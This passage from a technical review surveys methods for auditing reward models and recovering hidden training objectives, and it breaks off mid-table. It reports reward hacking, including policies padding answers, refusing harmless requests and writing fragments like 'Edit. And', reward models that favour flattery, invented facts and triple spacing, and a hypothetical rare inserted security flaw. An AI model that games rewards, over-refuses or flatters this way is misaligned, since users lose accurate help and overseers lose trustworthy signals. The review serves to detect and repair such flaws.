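$$R(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ can be any number that depends only on the prompt. This is the implicit reward from *Direct Preference Optimization*, divided by $\beta$ and shifted by a prompt-only term.

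The earlier worked example confirms this. Training raised the probability of answer A from 0.02 to 0.04 and lowered that of answer B from 0.05 to 0.025. Suppose a reviewer has one answer from each model and must decide which model wrote which.

| Who wrote what | Probability |
|---|---|
| Trained model wrote A, starting model wrote B | 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002 |
| Trained model wrote B, starting model wrote A | 0.025 × 0.02 = 0.0005 |

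The odds are 4 to 1 that the trained model wrote A, so the best scores differ by log 4, or about 1.39. The implicit rewards differed by 0.139 when $\beta$ was 0.1, and dividing that by $\beta$ also gives 1.39.

With only one answer from the starting model, the loss becomes the Bradley-Terry loss. The Alignment Auditor therefore estimates the same log-ratio, but can only approximate it with a weighted sum of fixed features that don't depend on the prompt.

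The contrastive method finds no deeper objective than the one a reviewer could calculate from the two models' probabilities, but it has two practical advantages. It needs only sampled answers, so a reviewer can use it on models that don't reveal their probabilities, as long as answers from the starting model are also available. It also produces a separate network that the reviewer can examine. The drawback is estimation error, especially for text that neither model is likely to write, because the log-ratio must be estimated from other texts instead of calculated directly from the probabilities.

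In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) use a similar idea for training. They fit a reward that uses a small set of features to distinguish expert answers from a model's own, then use that reward to improve the model.

#### How close the recovered scores came

Beigi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B separately on five published reward models, then tried to recover each one. They compared the recovered and original scores by rank correlation, which is 1 when both rank the answers in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

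| Hidden reward model | Rank correlation | Pairs ranked the same way | Overlap between the top 10% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 91.4% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 90.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 92.5% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 88.9% |

The overlap among the highest-scoring answers matters because reward hacking is most likely among those answers. The agreement on pairs is more concerning, because the recovered reward reversed the original model's preference in about one pair in seven and a reviewer could not tell which pairs those were.

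The method needs a fair amount of data. The correlation was 0.79 with 5,000 training examples and 0.89 with 50,000, and doubling that to 100,000 brought no improvement. A network of about 100 million parameters worked as well as one twice that size. Results were also about the same with Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B.

### Retraining on the recovered reward

Correlation on a fixed set of answers can't show what happens when a model is trained to maximize the recovered score. All these teams tested this by training the starting model again, with the recovered reward in place of the original.

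Joselowitz and colleagues measured how often the resulting models continued a set of risky prompts with toxic text.

| Training | Pythia 70M | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| PPO with the original reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| PPO with the recovered reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |
| PPO with a reward recovered from a badly trained model | 16.5% | 23.6% |

The result for the 70M model is good evidence that the recovered reward works as a training target. The 410M result provides little evidence either way, because the original training had lowered toxicity by only 1.5 percentage points, which left hardly any effect to reproduce.

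When Bou and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on the reward recovered in the first of their five rounds, they found a failure that their other tests had not made obvious. The model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". This is reward hacking, because the recovered reward gave too high a score to a kind of text that neither the starting model nor the trained one had supplied. With the rewards from rounds two to five, the model wrote fluent, relevant text, and its toxicity fell about as much as with the original classifier.

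For each of their five reward models, Beigi and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare the retrained policy's answers with the original policy's. The retrained policy won 45.8% to 49.2% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. They also compared retraining with two simpler ways to copy the original policy: imitating its answers, and DPO with its answers as the winners and the starting model's answers as the losers.

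| Model | Average score from the original reward model | Win rate against the original policy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Imitation | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| PPO with the recovered reward | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| DPO | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Original policy | 4.55 | 50.0% |

Retraining on the recovered reward reproduced about 94% of the original gain in score. The DPO copy came even closer without any separate reward model. This shows that a policy's behaviour can be copied without an independent account of the reasons for it, so a match in behaviour is limited evidence about objectives.

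A successful retraining test shows that the recovered reward produces similar behaviour when it is used to train the same starting model on similar prompts with a similar KL penalty. Other rewards would pass the test too, including the one in the earlier example, which adds 10 points to every answer to an angry message.

The test can also miss rare behaviour. Suppose training taught a model to insert a security flaw in response to one prompt in 100,000. A random sample of 50,000 prompts would include none of these prompts about 61% of the time. The recovered reward would then not reflect the behaviour, and the retrained model could still match the original on every other prompt.

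### Splitting the score into features

A recovered reward is still a network that outputs one number. To find out what the number depends on, Beigi and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into many features, of which only a few are active at once. They apply it to the last layer before the score. Because the score is a weighted sum of the activity in that layer, it also splits into a sum over features:

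$$\hat R(x,y) = \sum_i \omega_i f_i(x,y) + c$$

Here $f_i$ is how active feature $i$ is, $\omega_i$ is how much each unit of activity adds to or subtracts from the score, and $c$ is a constant. The autoencoder's training includes a penalty for errors that would change the score, so that it doesn't use capacity on features irrelevant to the reward. For example, an answer's score of 3 might be the sum of 1.8 from a feature for directness, 0.9 from one for restating the question, and 0.3 from the constant.

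#### The hacking index

The next step is to find the features responsible for reward hacking. The team collects answers that scored well for bad reasons and calculates each feature's average contribution to their scores, $\bar H_i$. A high average isn't suspicious by itself, since a feature for helpfulness may contribute a lot to every answer. The index therefore compares it with the feature's usual contribution $\mu_i$ and usual spread $\sigma_i$:

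$$H_i = \frac{\bar H_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

The table shows how this works with two invented features.

| Feature | Usual contribution | Usual spread | Contribution in hacked answers | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Repeats earlier points | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

A feature counts as suspicious if it raises the score of hacked answers and its index is above 2. The second feature meets both conditions, even though the first contributes more to the score.

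The method picked out 22 features for a policy that had learned to write overlong answers. GPT-4o labelled each feature from the passages that activated it most, and the labels fell into four groups: needless elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. The method picked out 19 features for a policy that refused too many harmless requests, and these mostly concerned stock refusals, hedging and mentions of safety.

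Beigi and colleagues then used the combined contribution of the suspicious features to identify other hacked answers. This method's AUC was 0.91 in an artificial test where the true quality of every answer was known, 0.88 for overlong answers and 0.86 for excessive refusals. Using the original reward model's score instead gave AUCs of 0.68 to 0.72. Simple rules such as measuring length reached 0.79 for overlong answers but no more than 0.63 in the other two cases.

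#### Four repairs

Once the score is divided into clean and suspicious parts, a developer can train the policy again to remove the hacking. Beigi and colleagues tried four ways to do this:

- Train on the clean part only.
- Train on the clean part minus a penalty for the suspicious part.
- Train on the clean part while keeping the average suspicious part below a fixed limit.
- Generate 16 answers to each prompt, pick the one with the best penalized score, and train the policy to imitate it.

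The penalty worked best overall. It cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. With InfoRM, the best existing method tested, the model still refused 14.5% of harmless requests. In the artificial test, the penalty also reduced the gap between the flawed reward and the true one from 1.86 to 0.41. Imitation was less effective on most measures but took only 5 to 10 GPU-hours for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 20 to 50 for the penalty.

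The successful repairs are better evidence for the scorecard than the labels are, because a plausible label can be wrong. If the suspicious features were unrelated to the hacking, penalizing them would be unlikely to reduce it so much without making the policy less safe.

But the index depends on 100 to 500 examples of hacking that someone has already found and labelled. It can help explain a known problem and find more cases of it, but it can't be used to start looking for an unknown one. A reviewer with no examples could still read the labels of the features with the largest weights, but Beigi and colleagues didn't test how many problems this would reveal.

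### Objectives in plain language

*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents Obj-Disco, a method for describing what training rewarded without starting from a list of known problems. It produces a short weighted list of objectives, such as "Increase response length and verbosity". Unlike the other methods, it needs the original reward's scores. It also needs several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

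The method builds its list one objective at a time:

1. Take 100 random prompts and find the 25 for which the current list explains the reward scores worst.
2. Show a language model how the answers to these prompts changed from checkpoint to checkpoint, and ask it to suggest objectives.
3. Have a language model score the answers on each suggested objective, and fit weights that predict the original reward from these scores.
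4. Pick the suggestion that reduces the prediction error most.
5. Keep it only if other language models score it similarly from its description and the policy's score on it follows a regular trend during training.

To check the lists, the team trained new policies on them and divided the new policies' average score under the original reward by the original policy's score. Obj-Disco consistently exceeded 90% with Llama and Qwen models and several reward models. But this measure can make a weak list look better than it is, because it doesn't subtract the model's score before training. If the original training raised a model's score from 0.7 to 0.8, a list that produced no improvement would still get 87.5%.

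A test on a reward model for helpfulness is more relevant to audits. Obj-Disco listed a harmful objective in 58.8% of 34 trials. In one trial, it listed "Increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts". Asking a language model for a complete list in one step never found a harmful objective. Choosing from 15 objectives suggested in advance found one in 44.1% of trials. The difference between this method and Obj-Disco could easily be due to chance.

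The team read answers from the final checkpoint and confirmed that the harmful behaviour was real, but the method missed it in about two out of five trials. The lists also varied. One included a small weight on reducing endorsement of illegal activities, almost the opposite of the objective above. A reviewer would have to run the method several times and treat each list as a set of possibilities to investigate.

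The intermediate checkpoints seem to help. In a small comparison, the full method listed a harmful objective in three of four trials, while a version given only the first and last models did so in one of four. Developers rarely release intermediate checkpoints, which is a serious obstacle for a reviewer outside the company.

#### Tests with people

In one study, 20 participants looked at examples of how answers had changed during training and chose the matching objective from four options. They were right 39.9% of the time with examples chosen by Obj-Disco and 25.5% of the time with random examples, about the same as guessing. In a second study, 16 participants saw an answer from the original policy and picked the most similar answer from four other models. They picked the model trained on Obj-Disco's list 35.6% of the time, more often than any of the other three.

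Both results are better than chance but far from reliable. People's scores for the objectives also correlated at only about 0.5 with the language model's scores, so a human reader may take a phrase on the list to mean something other than what the language model measured.

#### Replacing a harmful objective

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin also took a list with a harmful objective about illegal activities, replaced that objective with its opposite, and trained a model on the new list. They ran Obj-Disco on this model ten times and found no harmful objectives. If the model had been as bad as before, and the method still detected this 58.8% of the time, it would miss the problem ten times in a row only about once in 7,000 attempts. The experiment had no control trained on the unchanged list, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from replacing the objective and how much from no longer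 using the original reward model.

### The missing test on DPO-trained models

None of these studies reconstructs a reward from the behaviour of a DPO-trained model. Joselowitz, Bou, Patel and Beigi, each with colleagues, recovered rewards from policies trained with PPO. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin used PPO and a related reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO. They also tried one model trained by imitation, using how well it predicted the training text as the reward. Beigi and colleagues used DPO only to copy a policy and didn't try to recover a reward from the copy.

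The closest work on DPO-trained models looks at their internal activity. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, used DPO to train four models with up to 2 billion parameters to be helpful and harmless in one task and toxic in another. They used sparse autoencoders to simplify the models' internal activity and trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from it whether training had favoured a text. To train the probes, they rewrote texts in good, neutral and bad versions. They swapped the good and bad labels for the toxic task because they knew that training had rewarded toxicity, and a reviewer who didn't know what training had rewarded couldn't supply those labels.

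The contrastive method does not require PPO. Given enough answers from a DPO-trained policy and its reference model, the network should learn an approximation of their log-ratio, as it does for any two models. It is uncertain how well that log-ratio reflects the preferences in the training data. PPO applies the reward to answers that the policy writes during training, which are the same kind that a reviewer later collects, whereas DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. Xu and colleagues showed that DPO can make an answer more probable even if no pair contains it, and this would raise the answer's reconstructed reward.

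Researchers could measure this with the tools these teams already have. They would use a known reward model to label preference pairs, train a policy on the pairs with DPO, and reconstruct a reward from the policy's answers. Comparing the reconstruction with the implicit reward, calculated from the probabilities of the policy and the reference model, would show how much information was lost by sampling answers. Comparing the implicit reward with the known reward model would show how far DPO had departed from the preferences it learned from. The PPO experiments compare only the reconstruction and the original reward, so they can't separate errors in the reconstruction from errors in the training.

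## What tests of separate reward models have found

A reviewer who has a separate reward model can enter any text and read its score, so they don't need to infer the reward from behaviour. Outside researchers have had many open reward models to test this way since 2024, when the RewardBench leaderboard encouraged developers to publish them. The researchers' methods differ mainly in how they choose the texts to score.

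### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced exhaustive token search in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer, about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma. Because the search covers every token, the reviewer doesn't have to guess in advance which answers will be interesting.

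The team tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top 20 on RewardBench. Their scores differed a great deal. Two of the models came from the same developer, one based on Gemma and one on Llama. The Gemma-based model gave high scores to "love", "wonder" and the obscure word "sonder", and its lowest scores to slurs and words for violent crimes. The Llama-based model gave "freedom" its highest score, and most of its lowest-scoring tokens were fragments of computer code. The later comparison of Gemma and Llama showed that part of this difference comes from the base models.

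Christian and colleagues compared the models with people using data from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two Wikipedia topics they rank higher. About 12,500 visitors had made 1.8 million choices among more than 7,000 topics. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the visitors. This means that two models put about 78% of pairs of topics in the same order, while a model's order matched the visitors' for about 65%. The top-ranked topic was "Unconditional love" for five models and "Sports bra" for another.

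#### Low scores for identity groups

The visitors ranked "Black people" around 200th, but the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. In the one-word test, "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score of all tokens in the Llama-based model described above. The word "Jews" also appeared in some of the lowest-scoring short answers the team found for the Gemma-based model, whether the question was about the greatest thing or the worst thing. A low score is reasonable for an answer that names Jews as the worst thing, but low scores on both questions suggest that the model penalizes the mention itself.

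Christian and colleagues suspect that training for harmlessness is the cause, because rejected answers in the training data often mention these groups, but they didn't test this. The website's visitors are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the reward models weren't given. Still, these differences can hardly explain a gap of more than 6,000 places.

#### The wording of the question

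The team repeated the search with questions about the "best" and "worst" thing ever. For the best thing, nine of the ten models distinguished more sharply between mildly and strongly positive words than between mildly and strongly negative ones. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, though only five models showed the reversal clearly. A few answers, such as "depends", scored well on both questions, so a reward model's ranking of answers to one question isn't simply the reverse of its ranking for the other.

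This could matter for safety. Developers usually ask people which answer is better, not which is worse. Christian and colleagues suggest that this may leave reward models poor at telling bad answers apart. Testing this would require training reward models on each kind of question and comparing them.

Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, partly because positive words are more common in English. After the team corrected for that, the effect remained significant in eight models for the worst thing but in only two for the best thing.

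#### Longer answers

There are too many possible answers of several words to score them all, so the team started with a string of tokens and repeatedly swapped tokens to raise or lower the score, using the reward model's gradients to choose promising swaps. A gradient shows how a small change to the input would change the output, so this search needs the model's weights as well as its scores. One high-scoring answer about the best thing ended with "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!", so a reward model can give a high score to garbled text.

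### Finding which features raise the score

One-word answers reveal little about how a reward model treats ordinary replies. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, looked at full conversations from the HH dataset. GPT-4 labelled each text for 19 features, such as harmlessness, eloquence and positive tone. The team then estimated how much each feature adds to the score:

$$r(x,y) = \alpha_x + \sum_k b_k f_k(x,y) + \varepsilon$$

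Here $f_k$ is 1 if the text has feature $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, $b_k$ is the number of points the feature adds, $\alpha_x$ is a constant for the prompt, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the features don't explain.

One study compared two versions of a small open reward model, one trained on other data and one trained on the HH (helpful and harmless) dataset as well. The extra training did broadly what its designers wanted. Harmlessness lowered the score by 0.85 points in the first version and raised it by 2.09 in the second, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. The effect of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

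In 26% of pairs, the second version still gave the higher score to the answer people had rejected. Some of these were not mistakes by the reward model. Among the pairs that both versions ranked against the human label, when GPT-4 rated one answer better, its choice matched the human label only 34% of the time. GPT-4 rated the two answers as equally helpful and harmless in 73% of all pairs, so many of the labels may be close to arbitrary.

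A regression like this can't separate features that usually occur together. If polite answers also tend to be long, it may attribute some of the effect of length to politeness. A more direct test is to edit an answer so that only one feature changes, then score both versions.

### An automated search for biases

Editing tests usually start with a list of suspected biases, such as a preference for long answers. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had language models come up with the list. Their method works on one topic at a time:

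1. Collect answers from six open language models to prompts on the topic, and score them with the reward model.
2. Show a language model the answers and scores, and ask which features are more common in high-scoring answers.
3. Have another model add each feature to existing answers with as few other changes as possible.
4. Score the answers before and after the edit, and ask a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which version is better.
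5. Keep the features that the reward model favours most and the judge favours least, ask for variations on them, and repeat from step 3.

For a feature $A$, the strength of the bias is the average change in reward:

$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_{\text{with }A}) - r(x,y_{\text{without }A})\big]$$

The feature counts as a bias if $R(A)$ is above zero and the judge prefers the edited version less than half the time.

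The team tested Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The search produced 17 candidate biases in seven of the 20 topics. Ten of the 17 passed strict statistical tests for both the reward model and the judge on new prompts, with three different models making the edits.

#### Extra spaces and invented facts

The strangest candidate was a preference for three spaces between words when users asked for opinions about politics. A typing error in one of the sampled answers led the search to it. The table shows the results at each step, measured on small batches of prompts.

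| Feature added to the answer | Change in reward | Judge prefers the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

By the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.41 corresponds to a 60% preference for the badly spaced answer. The bias appeared in most topics that called for conversational text. A reviewer would be very unlikely to list triple spaces as a suspected bias, which is the best argument for automating the search.

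More worryingly, the search also suggested that Skywork-V2-8B rewarded made-up quotations from officials when users asked about events that never happened. Wang and colleagues recognized a more general problem and wrote a broader feature to test it, specific false details about the event. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, which corresponds to the reward model preferring the edited answer about 93% of the time, but the judge preferred it only 15.6% of the time.

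Some other candidates are debatable. One is a suggestion that a distressed believer in a conspiracy theory speak to a mental health professional. The judge may be right that this is unwelcome in a reply about chemtrails, but another reviewer could find it considerate. A reviewer has to read the edited answers before deciding that a disagreement between the reward model and the judge is a flaw in the reward model.

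#### What the search can miss

To see which biases the method would miss, Wang and colleagues planted biases toward three features that a program can detect: an opening such as "Sure", section headings, and lists. Whenever a feature was present, they added a bonus to the reward and subtracted the same amount from the scores that stood in for the judge. They also added random noise to both. They then checked whether the language model proposed the planted feature in step 2.

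It often did so even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. The number of sampled answers that had the feature mattered more. The language model did best when a good share of the answers, but not all, had the feature, and it couldn't propose a feature that none of them contained. Each condition had only ten trials, so the exact rates are uncertain. The test also covered only the first proposals, and later rounds could find rarer features, as they did with triple spaces.

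The method is therefore better at finding common biases than rare ones. A reward model that gave a high score to one secret phrase would probably pass the test.

Researchers who test for particular biases still find them in strong reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examined five open reward models, including three from the Skywork series, and found biases towards length, flattery and overconfidence. It also found sensitivity to the order of answers and to the style of particular language models.

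### Training a model to explain the scores

The automated search looks for general patterns, but a reviewer may want to know why one particular answer outscored another. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write such explanations. To test an explanation, another model adds the feature named in the explanation to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if adding the feature raises the score and removing it lowers the score. The team then trained the explainer with DPO, using explanations that passed as preferred examples and those that failed as rejected ones.

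The table gives the results for one of the three reward models they tested.

| Source of the explanations | Both edits change the score as predicted | Explanation predicts which answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of features | 21.1% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 74.6% |
| RewardExplainer before DPO | 32.3% | 73.6% |
| RewardExplainer after DPO | 48.4% | 91.6% |

Feedback from the reward model clearly helped, but more than half of the explanations still failed the two-way test. The last column shows why a reviewer shouldn't rely on prediction alone. An explanation can predict the right answer while naming the wrong feature, because that feature usually accompanies the one that affects the score.

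He and colleagues also used the explanations from another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, to find six likely forms of reward hacking, including padding, repeating the user's details and adding precise-looking uncertainty ranges. They added these features to losing answers and retrained the reward model to keep scoring the altered answers below the winners. Its accuracy on a benchmark of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so targeting the biases added only about 2.5 points.

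### Using the reward model to find its own mistakes

In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) search for individual mistakes without naming a feature. Their method, REFORM, starts with a policy trained to write good answers. At each step, it picks one of the policy's most likely tokens that gives the unfinished answer a low reward, while trying to keep the text fluent. The result should be a good answer with an undeservedly low score. To find bad answers with high scores, REFORM uses a policy trained on swapped labels and picks tokens that give a high reward.

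Pathmanathan and Huang generated such variants for 5% of the training pairs, kept those the reward model ranked wrongly, and added them to the training data for a new reward model. They then padded the test answers, or repeated, capitalized or misspelled harmful words in them. The new reward models were 35% to 45% more robust to these changes on average, though slightly less so to capitalization.

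On unaltered pairs, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on HH and from 68.8% to 67.0% on a second safety dataset. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so the drops amount to about three and nine pairs. The low starting accuracies are a greater concern, because a reward model that gets more than a third of ordinary pairs wrong makes many errors that protection against misspellings would not fix. Pathmanathan and Huang also point out that REFORM finds examples of failure but not the reasons for them, so a reviewer would still have to work out what the examples have in common.

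### A written rubric for OpenAI's reward models

All the results so far come from open reward models. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, studied models that OpenAI had trained on its own preference data. Their method, ARGO, looks for a rubric that leads an AI judge to make the same choices as the reward model. A language model writes candidate rubrics, a judge applies each one to pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning makes the language model more likely to write rubrics like the successful ones. The search minimizes

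$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{reward model}}(A \text{ beats } B)\,\|\,P_{\text{judge with rubric}}(A \text{ beats } B)\big)\Big]$$

so the rubric has to reproduce how strong each preference is as well as its direction.

The team compared two reward models, one that had learned from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and one that had learned from experts who knew OpenAI's policies. A leading rubric for the first model put relevance and concrete results above accuracy, and described such results as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also listed a preference for accepting the user's premise and for a confident tone. The rubric for the experts' model stressed following instructions, short refusals and not claiming to have done things the language model can't do, such as sending an email.

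The first rubric describes a reward that could encourage flattery and confident mistakes. OpenAI had already seen a flattery problem in GPT-4o, and Sodhi and colleagues mention it as the kind of failure such a reward could amplify. But the two groups judged different prompts and answers, so not every difference between the rubrics reflects a difference in taste.

In a test on web pages, a reward model trained on judgements of appearance rated a page with broken buttons higher because it had the better layout. The model's rubric gave most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to whether the page worked.

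For ordinary users, the rubrics matched about 76% of choices on new pairs, where guessing would match half. Some of the missed pairs may be near ties, but others may involve preferences that a single rubric for all kinds of prompts can't express. The match is only a correlation, since the team didn't edit answers to check that each rubric item changes the score. A reviewer could test suspicious rubric items with edits like those of Wang and colleagues.

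Rubrics trained directly on the users' labels reached only about 64%. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model averages out the noise in individual judgements and so gives the search a clearer signal. If so, a reward model makes the preference data easier to interpret, even for a reviewer who has all of it.

### Running the same tests on an implicit reward

None of these methods depends on how the score is computed, so a reviewer with a DPO-trained policy and its reference model could try all of them. The table lists the main changes.

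| Method | What it takes from the reward | What changes with an implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive token search | A score for every token | It needs far less computation, but very improbable tokens distort the ranking |
| SEAL | Scores for labelled texts | Length has to be one of the features |
| Automated bias search | Scores before and after an edit | The edits may introduce unfamiliar wording |
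| RewardExplainer | Scores before and after an edit | As for the automated search |
| REFORM | Scores for unfinished answers | The reviewer needs another policy to write the answers |
| ARGO | The probability that A beats B | The reviewer has to know $\beta$ |

Most of these tests compare answers to the same prompt, so the unknown prompt-only term does not affect them. In SEAL's regression, the constant $\alpha_x$ absorbs this term. SEAL's comparison of scores before and after training also becomes simpler, because every implicit reward is zero before training.

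Token search takes less computation without a separate reward model, because one pass through each of two models, the trained model and its reference model, replaces up to 256,000 passes through a reward model. Christian and colleagues tried a similar search using the probabilities of Gemma language models and found the results "messier". Words such as "The" and "A" ranked high, and some base models favoured "Pizza". However, they did not divide each model's probabilities by those of a reference model. The later study that used log-ratios found clearer differences after weighting the ratios.

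Wording is the main problem for the editing methods. Razin and colleagues found that implicit rewards lose accuracy when an answer expresses a familiar idea in new words, and an AI editor produces this kind of text. Triple spacing would be especially hard to interpret because it changes how software divides the text into tokens. The two scores would then be sums over different tokens, and the gap between them might be weak evidence of what training favoured.

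In one direct comparison, the implicit reward of a DPO-trained model revealed a bias about as clearly as an explicit reward model did. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tests for a bias towards the word "AI" by scoring answers to 1,000 prompts with and without the word. The explicit reward model gave the answer with "AI" the higher score in 76.9% of pairs, and the implicit reward did so in 74.4%. But a single keyword is an easy case for an implicit reward, because the word whose probability changed in training is the same one that appears in the test. Nobody has shown that the two would agree equally well on a bias that can take thousands of forms, such as rewarding invented details.

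REFORM needs a policy that writes good answers and a scorer that might misjudge them, but after DPO the same network is both. If training taught that network to avoid a certain kind of good answer, it will rarely write one, and the search will rarely find the mistake. A reviewer would need a second policy from another source. An implicit reward does suit REFORM's search in one way, because it is a sum over tokens and so gives every unfinished answer a score. An ordinary reward model learns only from complete answers, so its scores for unfinished ones are rough.

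With ARGO, the implicit reward supplies the same kind of preference probability as a reward model. It isn't known whether the implicit reward would average out noisy labels equally well. This is worth testing because, if it does, a developer who uses DPO could get a written account of what training favoured by training only the rubric writer.

### What only a separate network allows

Developers need only a score to find a bias, but some of what they do next requires a separate reward model. Pathmanathan and Huang, and He and colleagues, repaired reward models without changing any chatbot. They could test a repaired model against the old one and discard it if it was worse. After DPO, any training that corrects the implicit reward also changes the chatbot. A developer might be glad to fix both at once, but can't tell from the score alone whether the chatbot has become worse at something else.

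A separate reward model is also easier to share with outside reviewers. The automated search and ARGO treat the reward model as a black box, so a company could let reviewers submit text and receive scores without giving them any weights. It could do the same for an implicit reward if it had kept the reference model, but it may be more reluctant to, because those scores reveal something about the chatbot itself.

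### Open models and the leading laboratories

Apart from ARGO, these findings come from open reward models with at most 27 billion parameters. The SEAL study's model had 435 million, and the automated search covered one model family. OpenAI's reward models learn from millions of human judgements, according to Sodhi and colleagues, while many open ones learn from far smaller public datasets. Specific flaws, such as Skywork-V2-8B's preference for triple spaces, may therefore not carry over to reward models at OpenAI or Anthropic.

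The general kinds of flaw found in open models are more likely to carry over to private ones. ARGO found that one of OpenAI's reward models favoured answers that were confident and answers that accepted users' premises, which resembles the overconfidence and flattery in open models. However, the evidence is a summary written by OpenAI, and outsiders can't check it by scoring their own text with the model. A separate reward model helps outside reviewers only if they can get scores from it.

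## What the internals of reward models reveal

Black-box tests can show that putting three spaces between words raises a reward model's score, but not how the network computes the higher score. A reviewer who has the model's weights can also examine its internal computations, which seems easier with a reward model than with a chatbot because a reward model outputs only one number.

### Splitting the score exactly

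As a language model processes text, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds to that list. A layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token on its own. In a reward model, the finished list for the last token is the hidden representation $h$, and the score is a weighted sum of its numbers plus a constant. Since $h$ is the total of what all the parts added, the score splits in the same way:

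$$r = w\cdot h + b = w\cdot h_0 + \sum_{\ell}\big(w\cdot a_\ell + w\cdot m_\ell\big) + b$$

Here $w$ holds the final weights, $b$ is the constant, $h_0$ is the list before the first layer, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are what attention and the MLP add in layer $\ell$. A model with 32 layers has 64 of these additions.

Suppose a tiny reward model has three parts and two numbers in each list. Its final weights are 2 and −1, and its starting list and constant are zero.

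| Part | Adds to the list | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Early | (0.1, 0.2) | 2 × 0.1 − 0.2 = 0 |
| Middle | (0.5, 0.4) | 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6 |
| Late | (1.5, 0.6) | 2 × 1.5 − 0.6 = 2.4 |
| Total | (2.1, 1.2) | 3.0 |

The late part supplies 80% of the score and the early part supplies none. Real models usually also rescale the list just before the weighted sum, by an amount that depends on all its numbers. For any one text the scale is fixed, so the score can still be divided among the parts, but changing one part rescales the contributions of all the others.

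### Where the preference appears

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library based on this formula and applies it to two open 8-billion-parameter reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM. Each model scored about 695 preference pairs from RewardBench.

One of the library's tools applies the final weights to the unfinished list after every layer. In the toy model this gives 0, then 0.6, then 3.0. For each preference pair, Nadaf recorded the depth at which the gap between the two answers' scores first reached half its final size. The table gives the average depth, where 0 is the first layer and 1 is the last.

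| Type of pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Safety | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Correctness | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 | 0.68 |

In Skywork, the preference appears close to the output for every type of pair. In ArmoRM, it appears earlier on average, and the depth varies much more from pair to pair. An early layer with a small gap may still hold the relevant information in a form that the final weights don't pick up.

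In both models, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs for helpfulness, safety and correctness.

### Contributions don't predict effects

If the last few MLPs supply most of the score, changing their activity should affect the score more than changing other parts of the network. Nadaf tested this by activation patching, which replaces one part's activity on the preferred answer with its activity on the rejected answer, then runs the rest of the network as usual. The resulting change in the score measures how much the score depends on that part.

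Nadaf ranked all 64 parts by contribution and by effect and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

In Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs contributed 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points, but patching them had almost no effect. Patching the MLP in the first layer changed the score by 30.31 points.

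The toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose the middle and late parts both work from the early part's output and add nothing without it, and the late part makes up for the middle part when the middle part is missing. Removing each part in turn then has these effects.

| Part | Contribution | Fall in the score if removed |
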